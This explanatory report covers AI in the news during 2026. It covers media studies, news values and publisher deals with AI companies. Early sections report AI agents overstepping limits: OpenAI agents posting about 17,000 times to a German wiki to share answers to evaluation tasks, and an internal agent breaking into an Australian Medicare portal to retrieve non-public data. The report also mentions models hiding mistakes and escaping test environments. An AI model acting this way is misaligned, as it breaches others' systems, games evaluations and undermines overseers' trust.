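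OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company gave no further details. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had done it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

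Both accounts fit what the public knows. Staff can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule selectively against people it finds troublesome. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to see the messages, the rules that applied to them, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. The dispute affects other staff either way. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before, and employees who are unsure what they are allowed to share have a reason to tell evaluators less.

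OpenAI's *Raising concerns policy* asks staff to internally report good-faith safety concerns that discussion has failed to resolve. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the policy promises an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. OpenAI also promises to check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after it closes a case. Such a procedure may correct a problem without the public hearing of it.

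### Incidents that outsiders notice

The German website was DseWiki, a wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. OpenAI agents first managed to write to it on 24 May 2026 and went on to post there roughly 17,000 times, exchanging answers to the tasks OpenAI was testing them on. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting pages.

The wider public heard of it only because Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the open web in late August for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. They had no tip and no access to OpenAI's systems. With two colleagues, they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and Reuters reported their findings on 4 September.

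OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that story appeared, according to *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not fully address the accusation about executives. It did not say when it had learned of the incident. SiliconANGLE reports that visits from OpenAI's own network that resembled a person browsing first appeared in the wiki's records on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. If those visitors were staff looking into the problem, someone at OpenAI knew about it 75 days before the public did.

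Officials may have known more than the public, but it's hard to tell how much more. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when it received it. In the United States, Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face breach, he and Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

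Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June while researching medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The dates below come mainly from government emails and text messages that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises.

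| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
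| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which helps to explain why discovery took 54 days. It does not explain why OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the government. OpenAI sent its message to an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public. This was consistent with OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, under which the company generally follows the recipient's own reporting procedure. But that procedure suits a researcher who has found a flaw in someone else's software, whereas OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already used one.

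ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese complained about both the delay and the manner of the notification. The government caused part of the delay, since the prime minister's office heard of the email only nine days after it was sent. Australian security agencies had also failed to detect the breach. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

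Early reports disagreed about when the breach happened. ABC News reported that Albanese had given the date as 18 July, while *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he had placed it in June. The government's records, which give 19 June, became public on 23 November, when a minister tabled almost 100 pages in parliament at a senator's request. They also revealed the August date, which showed that OpenAI had waited a month.

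### The dispute over September's coverage

The wiki story broke the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could qualify as artificial general intelligence (AI with human-like general ability). Four days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and warned of systems that could soon hack anything and acquire real power. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). For the rest of the month, unreleased and newly released models made headlines around the world.

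The technology writer Karl Bode thinks much of this coverage was promotion that the press failed to recognise. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he argues that talk of doom helps companies overstate what their software can do and makes it easier to pass laws that protect them from competition. He says it also distances executives from their own bad decisions and distracts from present harms such as pollution and damage to workers. In his view, reporters repeated frightening claims from executives and from Coxon without asking for evidence.

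Some of the coverage deserved the criticism. VandeHei and Allen's Axios column repeated OpenAI's description of Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" alongside warnings that nobody fully understands such systems, and both statements make the product sound extraordinary. Reporters were also unclear about how long Coxon had worked at each lab. Huamani wrote that Coxon had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for a combined three years, and Bode puts the time at Anthropic at only four months. Both can be true, but the headline on Fortune's version of AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gave the figure as three years "at the lab". Linehan (2026) complained in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that media coverage of the debate left people without enough answers.

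Bode goes too far in the other direction in saying that Coxon and others offered "zero evidence" that software had become sentient and was about to kill everyone. In the posts Huamani quotes, Coxon wrote about hacking, power and resources, and did not mention sentience. By the time Bode's essay appeared, outsiders had documented the wiki incident, METR had investigated the Hugging Face breach, and Australia had announced the intrusion into its portal. These incidents show agents doing things their developers had neither asked for nor prevented, though they fall far short of showing that AI will kill everyone.

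Other insiders backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). People who work with internal models every day have seen things that outside critics have not, but they also chose a field where many people already expected AI to be dangerous, which may affect how they interpret what they see.

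In *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*, Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, suspects that a regulated slowdown would suit the leading laboratories because it would partly freeze their lead and let them cut expensive research while they prepared to sell shares. He is also wary of a subculture in the industry that spends much of its time imagining human extinction. But he accepts that AI agents often do things their makers neither predicted nor wanted, and he recommends looking at what a program did and ignoring talk of what it was trying to achieve.

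Several kinds of evidence could help to separate promotion from sincere warning:

- **Private documents.** If the warnings are promotion, people should sound calmer in documents that they do not expect the public to read. The one good comparison so far points the other way. In the private version of its August risk report, Anthropic put its research speed-up closer to its own danger threshold than readers of the public version could tell. That is a single document about the pace of research, and it has no bearing on whether catastrophe is likely. Records from lawsuits could supply more comparisons.

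- **What a warning costs the speaker.** Coxon gave up equity to leave Anthropic, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. The options were two months from vesting, as Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, notes. People seldom give up that much money to advertise a former employer. A chief executive who warns of danger while selling the product loses much less. Even a postponed release proves little if Marshall is right that slowing down can be profitable, so a delay that let a rival overtake the company would count for more.

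- **How companies treat bad news.** If OpenAI had wanted frightening publicity, the wiki incident would have provided plenty, and the company kept it quiet. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that the incidents themselves are marketing. A company could still gain from general talk about powerful AI while hiding cases that make it look careless, which would fit the pattern that Stan describes.

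- **Later performance.** When an insider describes an unreleased model as dangerous, an evaluator with access can test it, and outsiders can test it if the company releases it. This works only for specific claims. "Hack anything" is too vague, whereas a named task, a success rate and a date would allow a fair test.

The first two tests help show whether people mean what they say, but sincere people can be wrong. Only tests of the models can show whether the warnings are accurate. So far the evidence fits Marshall's view better than Bode's. The companies had commercial reasons to talk about the power of their models, but the incidents were real, and some of the people who gave warnings suffered for giving them. The claims about extinction went well beyond what the incidents could establish.

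### What outsiders can verify

A machine-checked proof requires the least trust. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the check again, and it does not matter who wrote the proof or why. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, but this takes much less work than reading the proof. The check does not show which model found the argument, how many attempts failed, or how much people helped. The public depends on the company or on reporting such as Mills's for these facts.

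A claim about a security flaw can also be checked, though often only by the organisation that owns the system. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its portal five days after OpenAI's email. The public could not repeat the test, and should not have been able to before the flaw was fixed. Reproducing an attack shows that the flaw exists, but investigators need complete logs from both the server and OpenAI to establish what the agent did once it was inside.

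Public traces can be nearly as good as a repeatable test. Anyone can read the wiki's edit history, so the scale of the activity is not in dispute. Identifying who was responsible was harder, because the agents posted under names anyone could have chosen, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft cloud addresses, which many customers use. This evidence and the visits from OpenAI's own network made a strong circumstantial case, and OpenAI's confirmation settled the question.

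When METR evaluates a system, the public trusts METR instead of the company, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a flattering result. A second evaluator with the same access and no ties to METR would make the conclusions much stronger. Regularly publishing the redacted material after a year or two would also help, because information that could be useful to a competitor today becomes much less useful as methods change.

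Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for its incident reports, because only the company has the logs. Admissions of problems are still more credible than favorable claims. A company has little reason to invent a story about its models hiding their mistakes, so the six September cases probably happened much as described. Nobody outside the company can tell whether they were the worst six or how many others staff had found.

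Anonymous accounts are easier to judge when a reporter obtains documents, sources agree to be named, or later events confirm a detail. Readers can also separate what a source saw from what the source fears. "The model got out of its test environment" describes an event that could be checked against logs, while "we will never be able to control it" is a forecast, and the source may be no better at forecasting than anyone else.

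A company's internal figures for how much AI speeds up research are among the hardest claims to check, because the company holds the underlying test scores and dates. METR has assessed Anthropic, but readers still can't recompute the result because of the redactions.

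## What news coverage of AI is about

Most people who hear about a laboratory's unreleased models hear about them from the news, which also carries many other stories about AI. According to The Irish Times' *Can we just have one day when no one mentions AI* (2025), AI appeared in 764 headlines on one Monday in August 2024 in Factiva, a large database of newspapers, magazines and other sources. There were 140 on the same Monday in 2022 and nine in 2015, though two of those nine were about the Chinese artist Ai Weiwei.

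Researchers use content analysis to study what news coverage is about. They apply the same written rules to every article in a sample and count the results. A headline count measures only how much coverage there is.

### Before and after ChatGPT

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (*Minds and Machines*, 2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch with coverage in the six months after. They chose 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. Earlier studies had relied heavily on The New York Times and other subscription newspapers, which reach fewer people. After removing duplicates and articles whose text never mentioned AI, they had 5,846 articles. The articles end in May 2023, so the paper is now mainly of historical interest.

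The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold. (The paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise, which these averages do not support.) At most of the sites, between 50% and 75% of the later articles named ChatGPT. These shares are weaker evidence that chatbots dominate AI news than they appear, because the search method probably inflated them. Ryazanov and colleagues searched each site separately for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning", so one of the three searches was specifically for ChatGPT stories. Some articles may also have named ChatGPT only in passing.

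The researchers used frame semantics, a method from linguistics, to study how journalists wrote about AI. A semantic frame, unlike a frame in the journalistic sense, is a typical situation with a set of roles. The word "warning", for example, calls up a frame with roles for a speaker and a topic. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the artists are the speaker and the use of such images is the topic. A program labelled the frames in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, because there were too many to label by hand. The researchers then compared how often each frame occurred before and after the launch, and read samples to find out why the numbers had changed.

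Frames for making statements and for leadership became more common, probably because articles quoted more experts, executives and politicians. The share of the warning frame tripled. Two people independently coded 400 sentences containing a danger-related frame. One coder judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of sentences from before the launch and 64% of those from after it. The other coder's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams, but vague references to AI's dangers also roughly doubled.

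Journalists thus quoted powerful people more often and wrote more about danger. But the frames don't distinguish products from research, so a sentence in which experts warn about AI gets the same labels whether they mean ChatGPT or a model that no customer can use.

### ChatGPT's 36%

*Hype, hope or harm*, by the media-monitoring company CARMA, examined 12,000 articles that 500 leading outlets in 37 markets published in 2025. ChatGPT's share was 36%, followed by the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek with 19%, Google's Gemini with 11% and Anthropic's Claude with 4%.

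Accounts of the study differ on what these are percentages of. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a trade-press story the company reposted on its own site, describes the 36% as a share of "all global coverage". Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* describes it as a share of "AI product coverage", a much smaller total.

The narrower reading, that 36% is ChatGPT's share of the coverage of AI products, is almost certainly right, because CARMA seems to divide each type of mention among the names it tracks. Chief executives made up 43% of the top groups of commentators but featured in only a little more than one article in ten, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. CARMA's follow-up study, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), lists shares for 15 AI companies that add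 up to exactly 100%. Percentages of articles would normally add up to more than that, since many articles mention several companies.

How often ChatGPT features in AI coverage overall depends on what share of AI articles deal with a product. If half did, ChatGPT would feature in roughly 18% of coverage, and if only a quarter did, about 9%.

DeepSeek's 19% also illustrates that the product named in a story does not reliably indicate what the story is about. Early in 2025, DeepSeek set off government bans and a debate about competition with China, and a reader could have followed both without learning what the chatbot was like to use.

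CARMA's other categories suggest that much of the year's AI news was about companies using AI. Among the uses of AI that articles described, automation accounted for 25%, decision support for 19%, and customer service and personal assistants together for 13%. Stories about businesses adopting AI outnumbered those about its effects on their staff by nearly ten to one. If AI news seems to be all about chatbots, that may be because stories about business mention them by name.

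Sanchis examined 6,006 articles from 45 markets in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's share of company mentions had risen from 4% to 17%, mostly because of its public disputes with the US government over military AI and export controls. OpenAI's share had fallen from 22% to 21%. Coverage of a laboratory can therefore grow quickly without a popular new chatbot, although readers learn little about how a laboratory builds its models from a dispute over military contracts.

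The use of AI for scientific research rose from 1% to 3% of the coverage of AI uses. This category covers scientists who use AI as a tool, so a story about how Anthropic trains its next model would not count. In Sanchis's results, national AI infrastructure was the largest subject within the coverage of AI sovereignty (a country's control over the AI it depends on), at 30%. This is also a percentage of one topic, so it doesn't show how much of all AI news was about infrastructure. The articles end in June, before the autumn's mathematical results and the disclosures about uncontrolled agents.

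### Positive in most places, cautious in North America

CARMA classed 57% of the 2025 coverage as positive and 13% as negative. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) found a much more negative tone in North America. It studied 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. A search for AI returned 48,201 articles. OpenAI's model GPT-4o listed three central topics for each, and Piper and Pearman kept the 8,924 articles where AI was one of the three. They also drew a comparison group of 4,000 from the rejected articles, with 1,000 from each region.

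GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated every article as positive, neutral or negative. After adjusting for differences between the models and the wording of the instructions, Piper and Pearman estimated these shares of negative articles:

| Region | Articles about AI | Comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

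The two models also wrote a moral for each story and reduced it to keywords such as "risk" or "innovation". Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI articles than in those from elsewhere. The gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman controlled for how negative the articles were. They conclude that North American newspapers are cautious about AI largely because they are negative in general.

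The comparison group supports this less than it appears to. According to the published instructions, Piper and Pearman asked the models how the story represented AI, not how negative the story was overall. Some comparison articles mention AI only in passing, and others may have nothing to do with it, since the search also picked up stories about Air India. The models may have rated the general tone of such articles, in which case the conclusion stands. But they may instead have rated a brief remark about AI, which would be little evidence about North American journalism in general.

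Piper and Pearman's result does not really conflict with CARMA's 57%. Their coefficients imply that about 25% of North American AI articles were positive, compared with 52% to 58% in the other three regions. CARMA's worldwide figures closely resemble those for the other regions, and most of its 37 markets are outside North America. If a fifth of a worldwide sample came from North America and the rest resembled the other three regions, about half would be positive. The two studies also used different outlets, years and rules for judging tone, which could easily explain the remaining difference.

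The 57% figure is out of date. Sanchis found that positive coverage had fallen to 47% in the first half of 2026, while negative coverage had more than doubled to 28%. Topics of the negative stories included military AI, lawsuits, misinformation and lost jobs.

Other studies of leading newspapers also found more caution than CARMA did. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three prominent US dailies wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a similarly critical approach in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between 2020 and 2023. Rasmus Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute, was less favorable to the press. His article *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites research suggesting that industry sources lead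 the reporting and that journalists often take their claims at face value.

Vicsek and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the disagreement. In their sample, articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. A newspaper can therefore be sceptical in its longer articles and still print a good deal of promotion in its product news.

### What researchers have not counted

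In *The coverage of AI in the news media*, Sanguinetti (2025) reviewed 55 studies published in academic journals between 2020 and early 2025. Most of them describe coverage as positive, speculative and focused on economics, but growing more critical as AI came into wider use. Sanguinetti cites researchers who wrote of Canada that "AI coverage is primarily business news". Twenty-five of the 55 studies mention ChatGPT.

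The field has large gaps. Of the 55 studies, 23 deal only with English-language media, and just four look at images. Sanguinetti also found very little work connecting news content with public beliefs, though many researchers consider that connection important.

None of the studies described here sorts AI stories into released products, unreleased research and computing infrastructure, so the complaint about chatbots rests on numbers that measure something else. Chatbots are prominent, but business use may well be the larger subject. There is no usable figure for coverage of research inside the laboratories. Striking headlines in the autumn of 2026 showed that journalists do cover unreleased models, but a few memorable examples can't show how much of the news is about them.

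### A coding scheme that would settle the question

A suitable study would not be especially difficult to do. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) is a useful precedent. It fixes four broad categories in advance, including newness and user experience, and derives the detailed frames within them from the articles. Other researchers can then compare their results without using identical lists of topics.

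The same approach would work for the subjects of AI news. Coders would give each article one main subject from the table below and note more specific topics as they found them.

| Main subject | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Released product | A model or service that customers could use on the day of publication |
| Unreleased research | A model that the public could not use that day, its results, or other unfinished work inside a laboratory |
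| Computing infrastructure | Data centres, AI chips, and the power and water they need |
| Other AI news | Everything else, such as company finances, AI at work, lawsuits and regulation |

A coder would choose an article's main subject by asking which one the journalist could not remove without losing the story. A story about something a model produced would count as coverage of that model. Coders would also record whether the article gives at least one full sentence of information about each of the other subjects. For instance, a long profile of OpenAI with two paragraphs on an unreleased model might count as company news, but the data would still show that it covered the model.

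Some headlines from 2026 are easy to classify. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) and "Amazon Launches AI-Enhanced Alexa for Prime Subscribers in the US", which Sanchis reprints, are about released products. Reuters' September story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* and Mills's Axios report on employees who feared their companies' unreleased models are about unreleased research. Political Wire's November story *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* is about infrastructure.

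Some headlines can't be coded without reading the article. Sanchis files "AI: Siemens Energy ramps up production in the U.S." under positive stories about the economy. But Siemens Energy makes turbines and equipment for electricity grids, so if the article explains that data centres are driving the demand, its subject is infrastructure. Sanchis also reprints the headline of an explainer on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military AI. That story would be coded as other AI news because it is about a dispute with the government, even though it almost certainly mentions Anthropic's models.

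The mathematics stories are the hardest to classify. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* is about unreleased research, because an internal model produced the result. Williams's article on the Riemann hypothesis, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, credits Claude, so a coder could not have confidently classified it until Mills reported four days later that the model was unreleased.

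The scheme therefore needs to record separately what a reader could learn from the article and what the best later evidence shows. This would slow the coders down, but it would produce one of the study's most useful results, a count of the stories about unreleased models that left readers with the impression that anyone could use them.

In December The Record published *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, about results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. Someone could reasonably call this a story about internet security, because the weakness would matter just as much if a person had found it. Under the rule about results, it counts as unreleased research. That rule is somewhat arbitrary, so the researchers should publish the totals with and without such cases.

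### Choosing and checking the sample

Four of the headlines above, including both about mathematics, do not contain "AI" as a separate word, so a headline search like the one in The Irish Times would miss them. Researchers should search the full text for general terms such as "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "data centre", then discard stories about data centres that have no connection with AI. They should leave out product names, since including "ChatGPT" would repeat the bias in Ryazanov and colleagues' sample. Omitting it would lose few articles, as only 209 of the 6,055 in that study's working collection mentioned ChatGPT without mentioning AI.

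The sample has to be large, because one of the important categories may be small. For a category whose true share is p, a random sample gives a 95% margin of error of e when it contains about n articles:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

If unreleased research makes up 5% of AI news, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 articles. Comparing years would take that many from each year.

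Two people should code some of the same articles independently. Simple agreement is a misleading test for a rare category. If 3% of the articles are about unreleased research and both coders miss all of them, they will still agree perfectly on that category. A better check would also give the coders articles whose correct codes the researchers already know, including many from the rare category.

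A language model could do most of the sorting, as it did for Piper and Pearman, but even a small error rate can badly distort the count of a rare subject. Suppose that 30 articles in 1,000 are about unreleased research, and that the model finds all of them but wrongly adds 3% of the rest. Those 29 false cases would almost double the count. People would have to read everything the model put in that category, as well as a sample of what it left out.

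The totals would show whether chatbots are the largest subject of AI news and how much coverage research and infrastructure receive. They would not be enough to show that chatbot stories reduce coverage of other subjects. For example, if a group of outlets went from 1,000 AI articles a month to 3,000, and the share about unreleased research fell from 10% to 5%, the number of articles about it would still rise from 100 to 150. Readers might be less likely to come across them, however.

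Researchers could test whether major chatbot launches crowd out other AI news by comparing coverage in launch weeks with coverage in the weeks before and after. If they do, the number of stories about research and infrastructure should drop during the launches and recover afterwards. The comparison would be unreliable for research, since laboratories choose when to announce results and may avoid a week when a rival is launching something. Infrastructure would be a fairer test, because councils don't schedule planning hearings around chatbot launches.

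## Why chatbots make news more easily than research

Newsrooms hear about far more events than they can report, through press releases, agency reports, tips and rivals' stories. Editors meet during the day to decide which ones deserve a reporter's time. They generally want a reason, which journalists call a peg, to run a story today instead of next month. Luck also plays a part, because an editor may revive a rejected story when a planned one falls through.

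Scholars call the qualities that help an event through this process news values. Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, compared the news media to someone turning a radio dial, who stops at signals that are strong, clear and familiar. They proposed 12 factors that they expected to help an event become news. One is speed, because a daily newspaper suits events that finish between one issue and the next. Newspapers therefore ignore the building of a dam but report its inauguration. Events also do better if they are unexpected, have a clear meaning, involve powerful people, or look like the work of particular individuals. Bad news does better than good news, partly because it happens faster: a fatal accident takes much less time than bringing up a child.

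Galtung and Ruge reasoned mostly from the psychology of perception, and acknowledged that they had no observations of journalists at work. For *What is news?* (2016), Harcup and O'Neill read 711 lead stories that ten British newspapers printed in November 2014, and recorded every news value they found in each. Bad news appeared in 62% of the stories, surprise in 49%, entertainment in 47%, powerful people or institutions in 30%, and good news in 19%. Their revised list of 15 values also includes exclusivity, conflict, striking pictures and the likelihood that readers will share the story.

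Neither study dealt with AI, and published stories can't show why editors rejected others. The lists suggest why some AI stories get little coverage, but nobody has properly tested them on AI news.

### A launch and a slow improvement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Anthropic's internal models improved unusually fast in the year to October 2026. That improvement may well have mattered more than the launch, but an editor would have found the launch much easier to use as news.

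| What an editor considers | GPT-5 launch | Anthropic's internal improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | One day, which OpenAI chose | About a year, with no obvious day to report it |
| Novelty | A new name and new features | The same kind of research, going faster |
| Named people | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Many researchers whom few readers know |
| Relevance to readers | Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT | No immediate effect on most people outside the company |
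| Pictures | Live video and screenshots | Graphs of test scores that Anthropic held |
| Could a reporter try it before the deadline? | Yes | No |

A reporter can get a story just by using a chatbot. In February 2023 Kevin Roose of The New York Times spent two hours talking to a chatbot that Microsoft had added to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and the newspaper put the story on its front page. Roose needed no leak or technical training to get the story, which was exclusive, surprising and entertaining.

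The internal improvement would have taken a newsroom far more work to cover. Galtung and Ruge pointed out that one interview is enough for a story about a person, while a story about a structure takes many interviews and a lot of data. METR's assessment of Anthropic would have taken one reporter more than six months, even with access that no newspaper gets. Slow progress can still make the news if somebody else does the work of measuring it. Once METR had published, AP could report the finding the same day, because METR had turned a gradual trend into a dated document with one main number.

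Commercial pressure also favors chatbot stories. Harcup and O'Neill cite research suggesting that newsrooms tend to avoid expensive stories and that overworked journalists readily use well-prepared press releases. They also cite a study of the five largest Dutch newspapers, which found that readers' clicks affected which stories editors chose. A product with a huge number of users can attract many clicks. The data site Voronoi found that press mentions of leading chatbots and visits to their websites rose together between August 2024 and July 2025. It concluded that coverage drives use, but the correlation doesn't establish this, since a product launch would raise both.

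### Companies as sources

Before a launch, a company's press office prepares an announcement, pictures and quotations, and may offer an interview with the chief executive. It often briefs chosen reporters early under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set time. The reporters get time to read the material and test the product without worrying that a rival will publish first, and the company gets a burst of coverage when it chose. Reporters may also worry that they won't be invited to the next briefing if they embarrass the company.

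Scientific journals also use embargoes, so research can be packaged for the press. But an experiment that stays inside a laboratory has no publication date, and the press office may not want to discuss it.

Companies led British coverage of AI well before ChatGPT. In 2018, Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, including running shoes and sex robots, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. Chatbots therefore can't be the original reason for the focus on products, since many journalists already treated AI as something companies announce when ChatGPT arrived.

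Two accounts of that study define another of its figures, 33%, differently. The Reuters Institute's announcement described it as the share of articles that relied on industry sources, while Nielsen later called it the share of unique sources who came from industry. Nielsen's version is probably right, because both accounts say industry sources were almost twice as common as academic ones, and the Reuters Institute's follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, puts academics at about 17% of sources. The follow-up looked at news mentions of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the United States, and found that a very small group received most of the mentions.

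*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) also found heavy use of industry sources in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked for commercial technology companies. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat noticed that the newspaper called company staff "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". The difference between this 67% and the earlier study's 33% doesn't show a trend, because the two studies covered different countries and outlets and counted sources differently.

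The words "chatbot" and "chatbots" appeared 180 times in Barakat's sample, while "large language models" and "natural language processing" appeared fewer than 20 times. This is weak evidence about subject matter, because a reporter might well use "chatbot" in an article about research since readers know the word.

Fame helps a few executives represent the whole industry. *Dream machine* (2026) analysed articles about AI and creative work. Altman appears most often, in 32 of them, followed by Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress, in 30. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, appears in four.

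Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which came to trial in spring 2026, had two famous rivals, a courtroom and the prospect of a verdict. In *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, Roth (2026) complains that reporters treated the public as bystanders to the fight. Roth wants journalists to follow the advice of the journalism professor Jay Rosen and report "not the odds, but the stakes". The criticism fairly describes a common kind of story, but Roth's article is an opinion piece with selected examples, so it can't show how much of the coverage ignored the stakes. The lawsuit also gave reporters useful documents by putting OpenAI's old internal emails on the public record, which a product launch would not have done.

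### Publishers that take AI companies' money

Many news organisations that report on AI companies also have contracts with them. Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) lists agreements between OpenAI and the Associated Press, the Financial Times, The Guardian, The Washington Post, Axios and many others. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering publishers $1 million to $5 million a year. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, reportedly got over $250 million across five years, and has since signed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. The two deals together could bring in roughly $100 million a year, a little over 1% of News Corp's revenue.

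Other publishers, led by The New York Times, have brought around a dozen legal claims against OpenAI since the end of 2023. Some publishers both sue and license their work. The Times, for example, is suing OpenAI while licensing its articles to Amazon.

The early deals gave AI companies material for training. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), the researcher Rob Kelly has logged 99 deals and finds that training is becoming less common in them. Deals now commonly let a chatbot draw on articles when it answers questions. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and Express, has an agreement with Amazon that pays according to use. A publisher with that kind of contract earns more if people ask the product more questions, so its managers have a small stake in the product's success.

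In *The OpenAI-American Media Merger Is Now Complete*, Romero (2025) asks whether the press can cover OpenAI without bias in these circumstances. The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis calls the payments "pure lobbying" in The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with Axios in latest media deal*, but he means that OpenAI is trying to head off copyright lawsuits, not to buy friendly articles. The case of the Brazilian newspaper Folha fits his charge, since Folha sued OpenAI in August 2025 and later settled with a commercial deal.

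No study has shown that outlets change their reporting on AI companies after signing deals with them, so influence on coverage is still only a suspicion. Some outlets with deals have still published damaging stories. The Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, and Axios reported that OpenAI's own staff feared its unreleased models. The deals could have smaller effects that no single article would reveal, such as fewer follow-up stories.

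Researchers could look for such effects by comparing coverage before and after outlets sign deals with coverage over the same period at similar outlets without them. Suppose critical stories fell from 30% to 20% of OpenAI coverage at outlets with deals, and from 30% to 25% at the others. The estimated effect of the deals would be the extra fall of five percentage points. The dates of deals are easy to find; Digiday, for example, dates Axios's agreement with OpenAI to 15 January 2025.

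Finding similar outlets would be harder. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* quotes a leaked pitch to publishers in which OpenAI said it was looking for "select, high-quality editorial partners". The Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* reports that OpenAI seemed to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Large newspapers may have changed their coverage for reasons unrelated to the money. A good study would therefore also check whether an outlet covered OpenAI differently from AI companies that weren't paying it.

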